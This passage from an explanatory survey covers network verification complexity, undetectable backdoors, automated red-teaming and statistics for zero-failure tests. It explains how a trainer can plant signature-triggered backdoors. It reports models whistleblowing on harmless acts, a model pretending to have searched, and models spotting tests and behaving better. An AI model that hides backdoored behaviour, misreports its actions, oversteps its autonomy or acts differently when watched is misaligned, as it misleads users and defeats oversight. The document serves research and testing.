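All these results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are built to encode logic puzzles. Soltanalian says that the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Nobody could have predicted from NP-completeness that the contest's winning verifier would settle every aircraft instance but fail to settle many of the vision-transformer ones. NP-completeness does give good reason not to expect one verifier to be fast on every instance, but the practical way to find out whether a particular trained network can be verified is to run a verifier on it.

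### Running the same network repeatedly

Verification can become impossible in principle when a network receives its own output as its next input, with no limit on the number of rounds. A controller such as the aircraft system works somewhat like this. Bournez and colleagues asked whether any starting point in one region can ever lead to a forbidden region.

When the number of rounds is bounded, the difficulty depends on how large the bound is compared with the length of the problem's description. If the bound is written as a row of marks, one per round, a longer run needs a longer description, and the problem is NP-complete. If the bound is written in binary, 30 digits can represent a billion rounds. The problem is then complete for a much larger class called NEXP, and it provably has no fast general method, whatever the answer to P versus NP. With no bound, the problem is undecidable, meaning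 that no program can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time.

The proof builds a network of width four that simulates any given computer program. The network stores the program's memory as a number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3. Each round of the network carries out part of a step of the program. A general verifier could therefore determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

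This undecidability depends on a number with endless digits. On a real computer, four 32-bit numbers have only 2<sup>128</sup> combinations, so such a network must eventually repeat itself, and a verifier with enough time could follow every path until it did. Undecidability is therefore a limit on the mathematical model, and the obstacle on an actual machine is again the amount of computation, which is enormous because 2<sup>128</sup> is about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

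### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, exact verification might take far less time than trying every case. A method that took 2<sup>√n</sup> steps would not run in polynomial time, but for n = 100 it would take 1,024 steps instead of about 10<sup>30</sup>. To rule out such savings, researchers relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some fixed c above 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on some puzzles with n variables.

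*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) uses ETH to study how verification time depends on the number of inputs. In a one-layer network, each ReLU switches on or off along a flat boundary, and these boundaries divide the input space into regions where the network is linear. The paper starts with a simple method, which is to check these regions one by one. With 300 ReLUs and two inputs there are at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2<sup>300</sup> possible on/off patterns. With five inputs there can be about 20 billion regions. The number of regions grows roughly as n<sup>d</sup>, where n is the number of ReLUs and d the number of inputs, and extra layers raise the exponent.

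If ETH were true, this enumeration would be essentially optimal, because no method could make the exponent grow more slowly than d. Froese and colleagues proved a similar bound for depth that holds even for networks with very few inputs. A reader could reasonably have taken these results as proof that exhaustive checking is unavoidable if ETH holds.

ETH is false. On October 26, 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its models, that solves 3-SAT in

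2<sup>O(n log log n/√log n)</sup>

steps, apart from a factor that matters much less. Anthropic released its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs. By late November a simpler refutation had appeared, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

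Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the strong version of ETH, but that a disproof was unlikely in the near future. Both ETH and its strong version were disproved ten years later.

A result that assumed ETH has lost its support, but it might still be true for another reason, as Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

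| Claim about exact verification | What it rests on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even at width four | Proof | Stands |
| No method is fast on every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Small random noise doesn't guarantee a fast method | NP has no fast randomised method | Open |
| Extra inputs raise the power of the network's size in the running time | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
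| Checking regions one by one is essentially the fastest method | ETH | Unsupported by ETH, but not refuted |

The condition FPT ≠ W[1] concerns Clique, the problem of finding k points in a network that are all linked to one another. It states that the running time can't be some function of k, however large, multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Molter (2026) explains in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* that ETH implied this condition but the reverse implication was never established, so the condition has not been refuted. The condition still allows methods much faster than n<sup>d</sup>, such as one whose exponent is the square root of d.

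No published paper seems to have worked out what the refutation of ETH means for verification. The latest version of Froese and colleagues' paper, dated September 3, predates it. But two proposed replacements for ETH have fairly direct consequences for verification.

Molter describes a hypothesis by Stefan Szeider about a special form of Clique on a square grid. The new algorithms don't refute this hypothesis, and it implies the old bound for ordinary Clique, that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. Froese and colleagues' translation starts from a close variant of Clique and keeps the number of inputs proportional to k, so Szeider's hypothesis should restore their bound on input dimension.

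The other replacement for ETH is an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. It rules out methods that take 2<sup>L<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps on formulas of length L, or the same with any other fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithm's speedup is too small to contradict it. They proved that the hypothesis carries over to any problem into which 3-SAT translates without growing much. Soltanalian's networks need only four ReLUs per clause, so it carries over to verifying them. If the hypothesis holds, the worst-case running time of exact verification is still very nearly exponential in the size of the network.

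These are again conjectures. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) acknowledges that current techniques cannot prove such limits for programs that may use their input in any way. A recent paper claimed to prove that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, requires essentially exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2026), in *Comment on "SAT requires exhaustive search"*, rejected the proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. The yes-or-no counting argument avoids this difficulty only because its tester is not allowed to look inside the network.

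### Why the new algorithm doesn't speed up verifiers

The saving in the new algorithm grows extremely slowly. If one ignores the constant hidden by the O and takes logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup> variables. With the actual constants, the saving is even smaller. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, that the better of the algorithm's two versions is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. This includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

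A verifier would also have to translate its network into 3-SAT, which is the reverse of the translation in the hardness proof. Describing the arithmetic of thousands of weights takes a great many true-or-false variables. Fortnow notes that the same growth in the number of variables prevents the algorithm from giving anything new for other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

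Practical 3-SAT programs already use a better method, called conflict-driven clause learning. When a partial choice leads to a contradiction, the program works out which part caused it and never tries that combination again. This pruning is sound, and the method often solves very large puzzles quickly even though its worst case is exponential. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the new algorithm will beat clause learning in practice. NeuralSAT, one of the verifiers in the 2026 contest, applies the same idea to combinations of ReLU states that can't occur together.

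### Failures that someone has hidden on purpose

Worst-case results don't establish whether anyone will encounter a network that is hard to verify, but cryptographic techniques can be used to build one deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier.

The company can add a hidden part to the classifier that reads some of the input as a message and some as a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a file. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Only the company has the secret key, which lets it make the signature valid by slightly changing almost any input. A customer who can only run the classifier would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from a classifier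 without the hidden part. The scores don't show whether an input is close to having a valid signature, so they can't guide the customer's search.

The guarantee assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The refutation of ETH gives no practical way to forge signatures, since the new algorithm is exhaustive search at any realistic size. The guarantee also covers only efficient testers, because someone with unlimited time would eventually find a valid signature by trying every possible one.

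A customer who can read the weights might notice the signature checker and remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction for this case, in which the company trains the model properly but tampers with the random numbers used in training. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, even a customer with the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the result from a model trained without tampering. But they proved this only for simple models with a layer of random features, not for deep networks trained in the usual way. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended hidden backdoors to deep networks and language models, by also assuming that the company can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing useful about how it works.

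Other replies tried to remove such behaviour without finding it. Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed in 2024 that this can work when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the correct function f is linear, with f(0) = 0. To get f(x), the customer picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If x contains a valid signature, adding r almost certainly destroys it, and the model gives two answers unaffected by the backdoor. The customer never learns whether there was a backdoor. Nobody knows a comparably simple pattern for a language model's correct answers.

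## How does red-teaming choose what to try?

Nobody can list all of a language model's possible inputs or prove much about its replies, so a red-teamer has to search. Lin and colleagues compare automated red-teaming to searching a graph, a set of points joined by links. The state space is the set of points, which includes everything the search could try. The search goal determines which points are worth finding, and the search operation is the rule for moving from one point to the next.

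The state space consists of whole prompts in some methods and, in others, of short fragments that the tester adds to many different prompts. The operation may be a language model that rewrites the last prompt, a genetic algorithm that splices prompts together and alters them at random, or reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for success. The operation corresponds to Shannon's h, and the judge's score corresponds to his f.

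Running a good judge on every reply is slow, so some methods aim at a proxy, a sign that is quicker to check and tends to accompany a model's failure. Shannon's piece count is similarly a proxy for winning. However, Lin and colleagues report that one common proxy is much more closely linked to an attack's success on some models than on others.

### Searching for a near-collision

The most literal use of Type B search for testing comes from aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The version they tested was for aircraft with pilots, and they had it only as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see.

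Each search begins with two simulated aircraft on courses that could bring them dangerously close. Until the system issues an advisory, the pilots' manoeuvres follow a statistical model built from radar records of real flights. An ordinary simulation samples these manoeuvres at random, whereas the stress test searches for a sequence that leads to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In chess terms, the manoeuvres are the moves and the system's advisories are the replies. A line of play lasts up to 50 one-second steps and ends early if a near mid-air collision occurs.

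The score for a line is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen manoeuvres, plus a fixed bonus if the line ends in a near-collision, or minus the closest distance between the aircraft if it doesn't. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, two steps with probabilities 0.1 and 0.01 contribute −2.3 and −4.6, and their sum, −6.9, is the logarithm of 0.001. The search therefore looks for the most likely route to a near-collision. If the score left out the probabilities, the search could report many collisions in which a pilot swerves into the other aircraft at the last moment.

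Subtracting the miss distance from the score gives the search partial feedback. A miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 6,000, so the search can improve before it has found a failure.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, but without a neural network. When the search has visited a situation N times, it picks the manoeuvre with the highest value of

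Q + c√(ln N / n).

Q is the manoeuvre's average result so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant, here 100. After 100 visits (N = 100), a manoeuvre tried once gets a bonus of 215 and one tried 25 times gets a bonus of 43, so the search keeps returning to manoeuvres it has tried less often. Because there are unlimited possible manoeuvres, the search adds a new one only while the number already tried is below 0.5N<sup>0.85</sup>, or about 25 after 100 visits.

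The team searched from 100 starting positions, with 2,000 simulated encounters for each, and found near-collisions from 18 of them. Given the same computing time, plain random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. These rates are a poor measure of the danger of flying, because the search was designed to seek out near-collisions. In almost six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of the system had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%.

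The individual failures were more useful. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot takes to respond. The pilot then obeyed an instruction to climb, even though the other aircraft was now above. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system gave all three aircraft the same climb rate to follow, because its coordination messages worked only between two aircraft. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

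Changing the score changes what the search looks for. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and the older system, TCAS, side by side and rewarded encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 the other way round.

The final score is unusually trustworthy for a test because it records whether two simulated aircraft came within the stated distance, which requires no interpretation.

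### Starting from a list of feared harms

Human red-teamers usually begin with a list of things that could go wrong. Lin and colleagues describe one list with five broad areas, 12 types of risk and 61 specific harms. The list acts like Shannon's h at the first move, because a harm that isn't on it may get no tests at all. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that coarse categories can leave out rare cases.

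Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a post about an auditing tool, explains how its researchers choose scenarios. They brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents and other people's research, and include situations that may matter only for future models. They then draft rough scenarios and discard those that seem redundant or uninformative. They try drafts on a few models and read the conversations to see what needs fixing. Sometimes they include older models that misbehave more readily. If an older model fails a scenario that a newer one passes, the researchers know the scenario can provoke a failure.

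Lin and colleagues find that people produce more varied and inventive attacks than automated searches do, but only automated searches can cover the possibilities systematically and work at scale.

### One model questioning another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model writes a test question, the target model answers it, and a trained classifier checks whether the answer is offensive. The target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters.

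They began by asking the question-writing model to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million questions. The classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. This stage has almost no h, because only the topic of the list steers the questions toward offensive replies.

Perez and colleagues then used these results to generate new questions. One method puts five earlier questions in the prompt as examples, picking each with a probability proportional to e<sup>10r</sup>, where r is the classifier's estimate that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 is e<sup>8</sup>, or about 3,000, times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. A second method trains the question-writing model on the questions that drew offensive replies. A third uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model directly to raise the classifier's score. One version of this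 drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

The comparison set was 2,598 questions written by paid people. About 36% of those were offensive themselves, compared with 2.3% of the questions the model wrote without steering. People mostly tried to provoke the chatbot, while the model also wrote innocent questions that got offensive answers. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches find different failures and complement each other.

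### Letting each result choose the next test

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that adapts during the test without retraining any model. A "challenger" model writes each test, the target responds, and a judge model rates the response. The system starts from a bank of stored test cases, called seeds, and tries each of 12 risk categories once. The categories include false statements, excessive refusal and an AI agent gradually exceeding its permissions.

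After that, it mostly picks categories by Thompson sampling. For a category with n tests and f failures, it draws a random failure rate from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), which gives more weight to rates that fit that record. It then tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose one category has failed four tests out of ten. A category that has passed its only test will beat it in 36% of draws, because one pass is little evidence. A category that has passed all 50 of its tests will beat it about once in 14,000 draws. Bernstein's chess program ignored every move outside its top seven. Thompson sampling always leaves each category some chance of being tested, though in a run of 1,000 tests the difference may be slight.

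Each failure gets a risk score, which like Shannon's f is a weighted sum with weights that people chose:

0.35 × severity + 0.25 × reach + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence).

The judge rates the first three from 1 to 5 and its confidence from 0 to 1. A failure rated 4, 3 and 5 with confidence 0.9 scores 4.05, just below the 4.2 needed for the most urgent group. A test that the target passes scores 0.

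Zhang and colleagues compared this with simply sending the stored seeds to the target. They tested seven models on three collections of seeds, and the adaptive system had a higher failure rate for every model that had a baseline. The gap was widest for agents using simulated tools, where the unchanged seeds exposed almost nothing. In a separate experiment they kept one target, Kimi K2.6, and tried all 49 pairings of seven challengers and seven judges. These are some of the failure rates:

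| Challenger | Judge: Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stored seeds) | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 22.0% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.3% | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 77.0% | 51.0% |

Across all 49 pairings, the rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, while replaying the seeds gave rates between 0% and 5.5%. The target was always the same model, so a failure rate from an adaptive search depends on the searcher at least as much as on the target. The choice of challenger accounted for 74% of the variation and the judge for 6%. The rest came from particular combinations of challenger and judge or from chance, which can't be separated because each pairing was run only once.

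The comparison doesn't establish how much the feedback contributed. Replaying the seeds leaves out both the feedback and the challenger, and a strong model might find many more failures just by rewriting each seed once. A control that rewrites seeds without learning from the results would separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated each component's contribution, and they give no confidence intervals.

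### Auditing agents

Some failures appear only after a long exchange. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing whole conversations, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a situation. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use. A judge model scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

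The auditor can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else. This makes the audit a tree search, with a language model choosing which branches to explore. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a conversation in the current version lasts up to 30 turns by default, and the judge can score it on 38 dimensions, such as flattery or awareness of being tested.

The first trial tested 14 models with 111 seeds. In one group of seeds, the auditor placed a model inside a fictional company and let it discover wrongdoing. Some models tried to report it to outsiders. To explain this surprising result, the researchers varied one feature of the scenario at a time. They found that models tried to report wrongdoing most often when their instructions gave them a lot of independence. Some tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into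 the ocean.

For version 2.0 in January 2026, Anthropic used 181 seeds and two auditors, producing 362 conversations per target. Three judges scored each conversation, giving 1,086 scores. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the larger audit that Anthropic runs on its own models, reports 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Even that is a tiny number compared with the 243 billion conversations in the earlier example, which allowed only 30 possible user messages. What an audit finds therefore depends almost entirely on who writes the scenarios and how the auditor follows them up.

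Making the conversations realistic is difficult because many models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better. In version 2.0, a classifier checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if the message looks implausible. Together with more detailed seeds, this cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%. But the realistic versions placed the temptation later and surrounded it with routine material, so some targets missed it, and their transcripts can look like good behaviour even though the intended test never took place.

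Two additions extend the search. Dish, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, runs the target inside the coding software that customers use, instead of letting the auditor invent the surroundings. Bloom examines one behaviour in depth, generating many scenarios for it and measuring how often and how severely it occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, applied it to four behaviours in 16 models, and its scores correlated strongly with labels that people assigned by hand. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that it will be independent of any AI developer.

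### When the judge is wrong

A judge that rarely errs can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model fails on one test in 100,000, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. A million tests will then give about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms. People can sort through a thousand transcripts, which is why Perez and colleagues recommend treating an unreliable classifier's results only as candidates. Failures that the judge misses are worse, because nobody reads those transcripts. Lowering the threshold for flagging a reply can catch more of them, but it also produces more false alarms.

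Searching for the highest-scoring replies turns up more of the judge's errors than random sampling would, because a harmless reply that the judge badly misreads scores as high as a real failure. In one example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the trained attacker asked how to find out whether a cat was a good friend. The target politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gave this reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic. Human participants in the same study never got a reply that scored above 50%. The researchers took this as evidence for automated testing, but the automated attacker may have scored higher partly because it was better at finding the classifier's mistakes.

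The judge's errors also affect where an adaptive search goes next. If the judge misses a failure, Thompson sampling counts a pass and becomes less likely to revisit that category. In chess, a deeper search can correct a bad value of f, but here a bad value makes the search less likely to run the tests that might correct it.

Zhang and colleagues had six other models review all 282 verdicts from one run. The reviewers agreed with the pass-or-fail decision 98.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the verdicts are repeatable, but weaker evidence that they are right. All the reviewers were language models, which may make the same mistakes, and the audit procedure showed them the original judgement after they had made their own.

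### Many versions of one failure

The "invisible" questions show mode collapse, in which a search keeps repeating whatever worked. CART also concentrates its tests, but by design. In one run of 99 tests, it found its first failure on the 13th and then used 67% of the remaining tests on the two weakest categories.

A chess program can concentrate on one winning line because it needs only one move, but a tester who wants to fix a model needs to know about all its separate weaknesses. The failure rate doesn't measure how many there are, since a rate of 40% might come from one weakness or from hundreds.

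Designers therefore add ways to keep the tests varied. Perez and colleagues penalised the question-writer for drifting too far from the model it started as. A smaller penalty led to more offensive replies but less varied questions. A method in Lin and colleagues' survey penalises prompts that resemble one another. CART gives its challenger short descriptions of the 12 latest tests and the five highest-scoring ones, and requires the next test to differ from them in features such as language, setting or format. Once a test drops out of both lists, the challenger may repeat it.

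### Measuring what the tests have covered

Software testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. Low coverage is a warning because a test can't reveal a mistake in a line that never runs. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of units that respond above some threshold to at least one test input. A tester could then search for inputs that activate units no earlier test had activated.

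The analogy with code coverage is weak because a network has no separate lines of code for separate situations. Almost every input uses almost every weight, and behaviour depends on combinations of units. If one input switches on half the units in a network of 300 ReLUs and a second input switches on the other half, the two tests reach 100% neuron coverage but try only two of up to 2<sup>300</sup> on-off combinations.

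Experiments support this doubt. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that pushing tests toward higher neuron coverage exposed fewer defects. It also produced less natural inputs and skewed the network's outputs toward certain classes.

Topic coverage is easier to interpret. CART sorts its tests into a 108-cell grid of 12 risks by nine abilities, and an empty cell is a combination nobody has tried. But a filled cell may contain only one test, and the grid can't reveal a risk its designers left out.

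### When random testing is the better choice

Choosing tests carefully takes time that a tester could spend running more of them. In 2014 Marcel Böhme and Soumya Paul worked out when this time is well spent for ordinary software. Their model divides the inputs into k groups, and within each group either every input fails or none does. A systematic method tests each group exactly once and takes c units of time per test. Random testing takes one unit per test but may test the same group many times. The aim is to test groups that together contain a share x of all the inputs the program will receive.

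The systematic method, taking the groups in no particular order, needs about kx tests, at a cost of ckx. For random testing, a group that contains a share p of the inputs is still untested after n tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. It therefore adds p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> to the untested share, which is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. All k groups together add at most k/(en), so random testing needs no more than k/(e(1 − x)) tests. It is cheaper on average whenever

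c > 1/(e·x(1 − x)).

The limit does not depend on the number of groups. For covering 90% of the inputs it is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than about 41 milliseconds to be sure of reaching that coverage as quickly. This holds even though the systematic method can recognise every group and never test one twice, which no real red-teamer can do.

The limit rises steeply as the target approaches 100%. It is 37 for 99% of the inputs and 368 for 99.9%, because random tests keep landing in large groups while the small ones remain untested. Rare failures are in those small groups, so a slow method can be well worth the extra time when looking for them. The formula also leaves out feedback. Lee and colleagues' tree search beat random simulation in equal time because it used each near miss to choose where to look next.

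Random testing also has to draw from the inputs the system will receive in use. Records of ordinary use can supply these inputs for tests of accidental failures, but not for tests of deliberate attacks, because an attacker may choose an input no ordinary user would send.

Böhme and Paul proposed starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method once it is expected to find more errors per unit of time. In their experiments, this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better.

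## What does it show when a search finds no failure?

A chess program needs only one good move, so it can overlook many others and still win, as AlphaZero did. But a safety claim such as "This model never reveals a customer's records" is false if even one input makes the model reveal them, including an input nobody has tried. A search that finds no failures shows only that the tested inputs passed. The tester still has to work out what that implies about the untested ones.

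The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a NATO conference on software engineering in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Unless tests cover every possible input, they cannot prove that there are no failures. But a search that finds no failure can still be evidence that failures are rare, and if the tester picked the inputs in the right way, it is possible to calculate how rare.

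### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use. A tester draws n inputs at random from that use, each independently of the others. One input passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The higher the failure rate, the luckier the tester would have to be to see no failures. To find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, set

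(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that any higher rate would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

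| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

The last column matters because people already send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A test of a million prompts would miss a one-in-a-million failure 37% of the time, and that failure would then occur about 1,000 times in every billion queries.

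Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, doubt that testing can support any conclusions about overall reliability. They argue that such conclusions depend on how errors are distributed across the untested cases, which nobody knows. The rule of three doesn't need that information. Its bound is the same whether the failures are clustered in one part of the input space or scattered across it, just as a pollster can estimate a party's share of the vote without knowing where its voters live. Their objection has more force against tests that somebody chose rather than sampled at random, and against the assumption that future use will resemble past use.

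### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one machine or 342 years for 1,000 machines running at the same time.

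In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing therefore cannot establish such rates for software. They also argued that using several separately written programs does not avoid the problem. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs will all fail together only once in a billion runs if their failures are independent, but somebody has to show that they are. Joint failures rare enough to meet the target are as hard to observe as the failures of a single very reliable program.

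Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking how long a clean record can be expected to last. Their argument used hours of operation, but it also works for separate tests. Suppose an assessor begins with no opinion about p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m will also pass is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

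When m equals n, this probability is about one half, so a network that has passed n tests has roughly even odds of passing n more. After a million clean tests, the chance of no failure in the next billion prompts is about 0.1%. An assessor can be more confident only if they had strong reasons before testing to expect few failures, and then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than the tests.

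Volume is one advantage language models have over aircraft. A service that receives a billion prompts a day handles three billion in three days. But those prompts come from real users, who would suffer any failures, and somebody has to judge all three billion replies.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation is easy, but it is valid only under conditions that are hard to meet. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists them: the tests must follow the pattern of use that the claim is about, their outcomes must be independent, the judge must be accurate, and the system must stay the same.

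People differ in how they use a model. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions were nine-tenths of the first kind would get right answers about 87% of the time, and someone with the opposite mix about 59%. The failure rate of GPT-4o is therefore well defined only for a specified pattern of use.

The assumption that tests are independent is also easy to violate. Suppose that 3,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each worded in 30 ways, and that all the wordings of a question pass or fail together. The tester then has only 100 independent results, so the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. The tester can't just drop the rewordings, though, because they sometimes matter a lot. Zhao describes an experiment in which changing only the format of the prompts changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

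If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. A new version of the model, or of the instructions and filters around it, may behave differently from the version that passed.

A search that finds no failure can still support a modest claim. Zhao's example is the claim that fewer than 2.5% of a customer-support model's conversations about disputed bills contain a serious failure. If the conditions hold, about 120 conversations without a serious failure are enough to support that claim with 95% confidence.

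OpenAI has tried something close to this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. They then compared forecasts with later measurements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

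Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Running more conversations through the same simulation would have made the estimates more precise but would not have corrected those errors.

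Overall, the forecasts also did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better when rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

Finding no failure is also weaker evidence if the model recognised the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for their simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Drawing tests from real use therefore helps make them harder to recognise, as well as helping with the statistics.

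### Why red-teaming gives no failure rate

The rule of three doesn't apply to red-teaming, because red-teamers choose inputs they think are likely to cause failures. A model that fails 40% of these tests might fail only once in a million ordinary conversations, while a model that passes them all might fail more often than that, on inputs the red-teamers never considered.

Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to decide whether a system is good enough to accept, and illustrates the difference with Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of faults found or fixed is therefore a poor measure of how often the system fails.

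OpenAI's forecasts provide some direct evidence on this for language models. Williams and colleagues compared their method with a standard set of difficult prompts, all taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts based on the difficult prompts were right about whether the rate would rise or fall 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Forecasts based on ordinary conversations were right 92% of the time for the same categories.

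A clean red-teaming exercise shows that the model passed those particular tests. If the tests included attacks that worked on an earlier version, it also shows that those attacks no longer work unmodified. Beyond that, its value as evidence depends on how likely the exercise was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some serious weakness. If the exercise had an 80% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the tester's estimate to 17%. If the exercise had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls only to 47%. Readers therefore need an estimate of the detection rate to judge what "no failures found" means.

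The rule of three can still be applied to complete runs of an automated attacker. If the attacker starts afresh 30 times, with the same settings and budget, and no run finds a failure, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 10% of such runs would find one. This bound applies only to that attacker and setup. A better attacker, or the same one with different instructions, may succeed much more often.

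### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

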